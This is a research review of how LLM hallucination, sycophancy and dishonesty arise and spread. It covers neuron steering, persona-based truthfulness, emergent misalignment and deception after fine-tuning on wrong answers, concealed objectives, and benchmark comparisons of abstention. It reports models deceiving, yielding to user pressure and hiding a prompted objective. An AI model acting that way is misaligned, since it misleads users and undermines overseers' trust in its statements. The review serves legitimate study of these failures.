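In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) intervened on individual neurons. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then used a sparse probe to select the neurons that best predicted errors, usually fewer than 1 in 1,000. They multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four tests unrelated to trivia.

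Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), rely on misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Lower factors generally had the opposite effect, though some models' scores rose and fell irregularly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to give users what they ask for.

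A signal found in trivia therefore affected behavior in several other settings, but none of the four tests measures ordinary factual errors. Gao and colleagues write that suppressing the neurons isn't enough for effective control, because a developer must also keep the model helpful. For example, the test with misleading documents counts following a supplied document as a fault, but retrieval-augmented generation depends on models following the documents they are given.

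Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models and measured factual accuracy.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedicine | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

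Accuracy fell whether Cavus and colleagues suppressed or amplified the neurons. They take the statistically significant drop after suppression as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but if these neurons caused factual errors, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. A drop in both cases looks more like general damage. The neurons were also far from unique, since 19 of the 22 selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons that the probe had not selected. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three groups of questions.

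Vankadaru and colleagues tested the same kind of control in medicine on three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four sets of medical questions. Their probes detected errors with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. They then steered each model at the layer where detection worked best, using the neurons that contributed most, the main pattern of variation in the activations, or the average difference in activations between wrong and right answers.

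Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012, while changing random neurons shifted it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Stronger steering did not make answers more accurate, and targeted steering did not significantly beat the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Some combinations had fewer than 50 errors to test on. The researchers also steered only one layer at a time, so a broader intervention might still work.

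The probes may also have detected less than their scores suggest. Error rates varied widely between question sets, from 5% to 74% for the medical model Meditron. If the main scores pool all four sets, as the published counts imply, a rule based only on which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, compared with 0.80 and 0.77 for the probes. A signal that mostly identifies the question set would be of little use for correcting answers.

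Llama is a better example of a model with a signal that is readable but not controllable. The same rule would score only 0.67 on Llama, compared with 0.86 for the probe. Probes trained and tested within a single question set scored between 0.79 and 0.97.

### The persona hypothesis

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect truthfulness to spread between subjects. Models learn from text by many writers. Some of these writers are reliable on most subjects, and their writing shares features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that recognizes these features can treat reliable writers as one group, a truthful "persona", and predict what a member of the group would write about other subjects. Fine-tuning on a few true answers could then move the model toward this persona on every subject.

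To test this, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on 80% of the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. They tested it on the remaining 164 questions, which depend on different facts, and on 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, BigBench. As controls, they trained other versions on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the share of truthful answers.

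| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BigBench, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Neither control improved results on TruthfulQA, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the model's improvement. The model also improved on whole categories left out of its training, such as a group that included law, health and economics. Training on a fifth of the questions produced the full effect, which suggests that the model was adopting an existing pattern rather than learning new facts.

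However, Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to contradict the question, which would help in every category. The much smaller gain on BigBench, which is within the margin of error, fits that explanation.

In a second experiment, they trained small transformers on equations attributed to invented writers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. When some writers were truthful about nearly all operators, the model treated a truthful writer as truthful about an operator it had never seen that writer use. It did not do this consistently when each writer was truthful about a different subset of operators. Whether truthfulness generalized therefore depended on whether the training data included a group of writers who were reliable across operators.

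The activations just before the answer contained both the true and the false result, no matter which kind of writer the equation named. In this small model, the persona apparently determined which of the two answers the model wrote.

### False answers in one field

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on wrong answers in any one field caused broadly misaligned behavior, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones.

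Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether dishonesty spreads in the same way. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct or incorrect answers in mathematics, medicine or coding, then measured its honesty on MASK. On the part of MASK that asks for facts, the honesty score was 57% after training on correct mathematics and 34% after training on incorrect mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55% and 38%. However, training on incorrect mathematics did not lower honesty on the part that asks for disinformation.

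A small amount of bad data can make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues trained models on data that was 1% wrong medical answers and 99% ordinary instructions, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by a quarter and Llama's fell by 8%. Llama's results on a second test of deception were erratic, and it deceived less with 5% bad data than with none.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 harmful training sets. They measured eight behaviors separately, using 3,202 test items, and removed any item whose subject appeared in the training data. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They express each change as a share of the room the behavior had to get worse:

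$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For hallucination, r is the share of false answers among the model's coherent answers, excluding refusals. If that share rises from 30% to 58%, Δ is 0.28/0.70, or 0.4. The table gives averages over the training sets. Capability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

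| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.41 | +1.0 point |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.58 | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 | +0.6 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.59 | +1.3 points |
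| Gemma-4-31B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.43 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.2 points |

Six of the eight models hallucinated more on subjects outside their training data. The controls barely changed, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the wording of the tests explains the increase. The two newest models hallucinated no more than before, but it is too early to conclude that newer models are immune. Domingues and colleagues note that their method adapted attention in only a quarter of Qwen3.8-27B's layers, which may have weakened the training. They also did only one training run for each combination of model and training set.

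The amount of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the target task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided both the misalignment and the loss of truthfulness while keeping over 90% of the task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but this recovery largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

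### What spreads

A model that gives more false answers after narrow training may have lost knowledge, or it may have become more willing to contradict what it has learned. Most of the evidence favors the second explanation. MASK compares each model's answers with its own neutral answers, so the declines that Hu and colleagues found can't be due to ignorance alone. In their mixed-data experiments, scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive without hallucinating more, which would be odd if it had forgotten facts.

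In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with harmless falsehoods. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer to a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower places it in Madrid, while an answer at the worst level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions designed to reveal misaligned attitudes. After training on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability.

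The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers to new questions in the trained subject, but still gave the right answer a higher probability when it appeared as one of several choices. They had apparently kept much of the knowledge that their answers contradicted. Results from a truthfulness probe were less clear, because the probe became worse at separating right answers from wrong as the training answers got worse.

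In a second experiment, they taught the model a false version of one recent event at a time, using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. For 11 of 12 events, the story-based answers caused less misalignment. Among models trained on the instructed answers, misalignment was also higher when a probe still favored the true version more strongly (correlation 0.96). This supports the idea that the harm comes from training a model to say what it represents as false, though the two sets of answers also differed in wording. It also fits poorly with the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that subtle errors do slightly more damage than obvious ones.

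Filters for harmful content would miss this kind of data. One safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-event dataset, although it caught most of the bad medical and financial advice.

Whether a model has lost the facts or is just less willing to state them matters less to users, who receive more false statements either way, than it does for repair. A model that still has the facts doesn't need to learn them again. For example, steering the model trained on risky financial advice toward honesty more than restored its honesty score, though its share of misaligned answers fell only from 41% to between 21% and 24%.

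### Training for honesty

Far fewer experiments have tested whether training models to be honest in one setting makes them more honest in others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit their own mistakes on simple tasks. The models also became more honest in very different settings, including when asked about an objective that a prompt had told them to hide. Because these admissions come after the fact, they don't show that the models made fewer false statements in the first place. The prompt may also have given the models only a weak incentive to hide the objective, and it could be harder to get a model to reveal an objective acquired in training.

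*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) shows why such experiments need a control. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on examples of honest behavior, such as an assistant admitting that it had just lied. Honesty scores were high afterward, but they were also high after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses not designed to teach honesty. Fine-tuning on almost any helpful responses might weaken a habit of concealment created by earlier training.

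*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on correct answers to medical exam questions or multi-step factual questions made models worse at admitting ignorance. A repair that changes only a small part of the model restored this ability on most of five honesty tests and preserved accuracy on the trained task. The models could therefore still recognize questions they couldn't answer, but had mainly stopped saying so.

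Falsehood seems to spread more easily than truthfulness. Alpaca began with 54% truthful answers on the BigBench questions. Training it to answer falsely lowered that share by 23 points, while training it to answer truthfully raised it by 5. Alpaca had about as much room to improve as to get worse, so a ceiling doesn't explain the difference. The controls in the study by Domingues and colleagues also suggest this, since good answers to the same prompts barely changed the models.

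One likely reason is that these models had already learned to give mostly truthful answers, so training on more of them changed little. A model's knowledge also limits how much it can improve. It can give a false answer about any subject, but it can give a true one only if it has the fact or can work it out. Training for truthfulness can correct errors that contradict the model's knowledge, and it may lead the model to admit ignorance more often.

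## Measurements of released models across subjects

Developers seldom disclose how they trained a commercial model, so outsiders can't trace its errors to a particular method. But outsiders can give many models the same questions and check whether the models that answer more of them correctly also guess less. They can also check whether a model that does well in one subject or task does well in others.

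### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The task type is the same in every domain. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative publications and remove ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer without documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

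Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

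Because a wrong answer loses one point, a model should gain from answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that abstained on everything would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. A low hallucination rate can also mean little by itself. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

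The original benchmark had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version.

### Knowledge and restraint in current models

The net score S, accuracy A and hallucination rate H, written as fractions, are related by S = A − H(1 − A). Any two of them therefore give the third:

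$$A = \frac{S+H}{1+H}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy is 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The table combines published figures with ones calculated this way. The 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions |
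|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | At most 49% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

Argon's net score is not among the top three, the third of which is 46, and this sets an upper limit on its accuracy. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

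Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it gives more than four times as many false answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may prefer Carbon, even though its accuracy is 9 points lower.

In this table, the more accurate models guess more. That doesn't show that knowledge causes guessing, because most of these models were included for leading on one measure or another. A model that was inaccurate and also guessed often would not be in the table.

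### New versions and effort settings

A new version of a model can guess much less often than the previous version, even if it knows no more. The next table uses results for the original questions that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 56% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% |
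| GPT-5.2, extra high | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 46% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 45% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, reasoning | 17% | 26% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but has a much lower hallucination rate, which raised the net score from 16 to 33. OpenAI's models later changed in a similar way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that their hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

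Effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before answering, also change the hallucination rate, but not always in the same direction. Raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to extra high increased the share of questions it answered correctly by about 6 points and the share it answered incorrectly by about 7. Maximum effort lowered Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate by 15 points and left its accuracy almost unchanged. A model's place in a ranking by hallucination rate therefore depends partly on the effort setting the testers chose.

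Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

### The breakdown by subject

No model led in every subject in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, while Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The rankings of weaker models also varied by subject. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

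The net score depends on both how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it declines to answer instead of answering wrongly, so these rankings do not show which of the two varies between subjects. Over all questions, Grok 4 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% to 36%) but had a higher hallucination rate (64% to about 49%). Grok 4 could have led in health because it answered more health questions correctly, because it guessed less often there than in other subjects, or both.

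Chance may also explain some of the changes in which model leads from subject to subject. If a subject has 1,000 questions and a model gets 36% right and 31% wrong, its net score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The best overall score at the time was only 4.8, and three models scored above zero, so small differences could decide which of the leading models came first in a subject.

Artificial Analysis presents its current subject results as a chart that colors each model's net score relative to the best and worst in that subject. The chart gives no numbers and does not separate accuracy from guessing, so readers can't use it to tell whether the model that guesses least in law also guesses least in medicine and software, or to calculate a rank correlation between subjects. Jackson and colleagues released 600 questions from the original version that researchers could run, but warn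 against relying on subject results from so small a set, which has only about 100 questions per subject.

### Recall, search, documents and images

Google's FACTS suite has published figures for a comparison between types of task. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 commercial models in four ways:

- Recall: 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. The answers appear in Wikipedia, but five open models all failed to give them.
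- Search: 1,884 questions, many requiring several steps, that models answer with the same web search tool.
- Grounding: long responses that must rely only on a supplied document. A single unsupported claim makes a response inaccurate, and so does evading the request.
- Images: about 1,500 questions about pictures. A response must cover the essential facts without contradicting any known ones.

A rank correlation shows whether two tests put the models in a similar order. Each model gets a rank on both tests, and d is the difference between its two ranks. With n models and no ties,

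$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the calculation for recall and search, with ranks in parentheses. It covers accuracy and restraint, measured as the share of abstentions among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy: recall | Accuracy: search | d² | Restraint: recall | Restraint: search | d² |
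|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% (1) | 84% (1) | 0 | 6% (13) | 27% (12) | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% (2) | 64% (13) | 121 | 5% (14) | 35% (9) | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 59% (3) | 75% (3) | 0 | 19% (8) | 22% (13) | 25 |
| o3 | 57% (4) | 75% (4) | 0 | 4% (15) | 29% (11) | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 56% (5) | 78% (2) | 9 | 30% (5) | 41% (8) | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% (6) | 65% (12) | 36 | 8% (11) | 10% (15) | 16 |
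| GPT-5.1 | 43% (7) | 62% (14) | 49 | 20% (7) | 35% (10) | 9 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33% (8) | 65% (11) | 9 | 45% (3) | 77% (1) | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% (9) | 60% (15) | 36 | 7% (12) | 54% (7) | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% (10) | 73% (5) | 25 | 20% (6) | 63% (6) | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29% (11) | 70% (6) | 25 | 44% (4) | 74% (2) | 4 |
| o4-mini | 20% (12) | 66% (10) | 4 | 13% (10) | 21% (14) | 16 |
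| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% (13) | 66% (9) | 16 | 57% (2) | 67% (4) | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% (14) | 68% (7) | 49 | 80% (1) | 70% (3) | 4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% (15) | 67% (8) | 49 | 17% (9) | 64% (5) | 16 |
| Total | | | 428 | | | 174 |

For accuracy, ρ is 1 − (6 × 428)/(15 × 224), or 0.24. (The paper's summary gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet 74.5% on search instead of 69.8%, which would make ρ 0.23.) For restraint, ρ is 1 − (6 × 174)/(15 × 224), or 0.69. With 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

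### Whether the four accuracy scores move together

The same calculation for the other pairs gives accuracy correlations of 0.28 between recall and grounding and 0.04 between search and grounding. Accuracy on images correlates at 0.54 with both recall and grounding, but at −0.09 with search. A model's rank can vary widely across these categories. o3 ranks fourth on recall and search but fourteenth on grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second on grounding and last on search.

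How Google built the tests may explain some of this. Cheng and colleagues removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and used Gemini models to filter parts of the set further. This probably lowered the search scores of Gemini models from that period. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between recall and search rises from 0.24 to 0.47.

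The grounding scores are also noisy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judge the responses, agreed with human raters on only 72% and 76% of a test sample, respectively. They also rank third and second on the test they judge. Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favor their own outputs, but averaging the two judges' scores may not remove that advantage.

### Whether restraint carries over

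The correlation of 0.69 suggests that a tendency to abstain carries over between tasks better than accuracy does. But this result depends heavily on Anthropic's four Claude models, which are all among the six most restrained on both tests. Without them, the correlation for restraint falls to 0.34, while the correlation for accuracy over the same 11 models is 0.39. The data therefore fit the idea that a developer's training can give its models a general habit of abstaining, but provide little evidence of such a habit in the other models.

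How often models abstain on questions they miss also depends on the task. All the models except GPT-5 mini abstained on a larger share of their missed questions when they could search. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 7% on recall questions to 54% with search. A failed search may be a clearer sign to a model that it lacks the answer than a weak memory is, though the search questions were also harder in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate on recall questions is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves with a search tool.

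How often a model abstains is also a poor measure of how well it chooses when to abstain. On recall, GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% of questions and answered half of the rest correctly. Grok 4 Fast had almost the same overall accuracy, but it abstained on only 14% and answered 18% of the rest correctly. These figures don't show how many abstentions were needless.

### Other explanations for the differences

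Gemini 3.1 Pro guesses less than Gemini 3 Pro, possibly because Google rewarded abstention in training, or possibly because the newer model reasons differently before answering. Even if abstention training was the cause, outsiders don't know which subjects it covered. A model that abstains well in both law and medicine may have been trained to abstain in both, or it may have learned to in one and generalized to the other.

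Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with a fallback enabled, so their scores may include another model's answers.

General ability makes correlations between subjects hard to interpret. A larger model with more training data will usually know more law and more medicine, so its scores in both will rise even if it learned the two sets of facts separately. Comparing models of equal accuracy removes part of this effect. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were both 39% accurate on AA-Omniscience, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, a difference that knowledge alone can't explain. If Artificial Analysis published accuracy and hallucination rates for each subject, researchers could repeat this comparison within law, medicine and software, and see whether the same models have the lowest hallucination rates in each.
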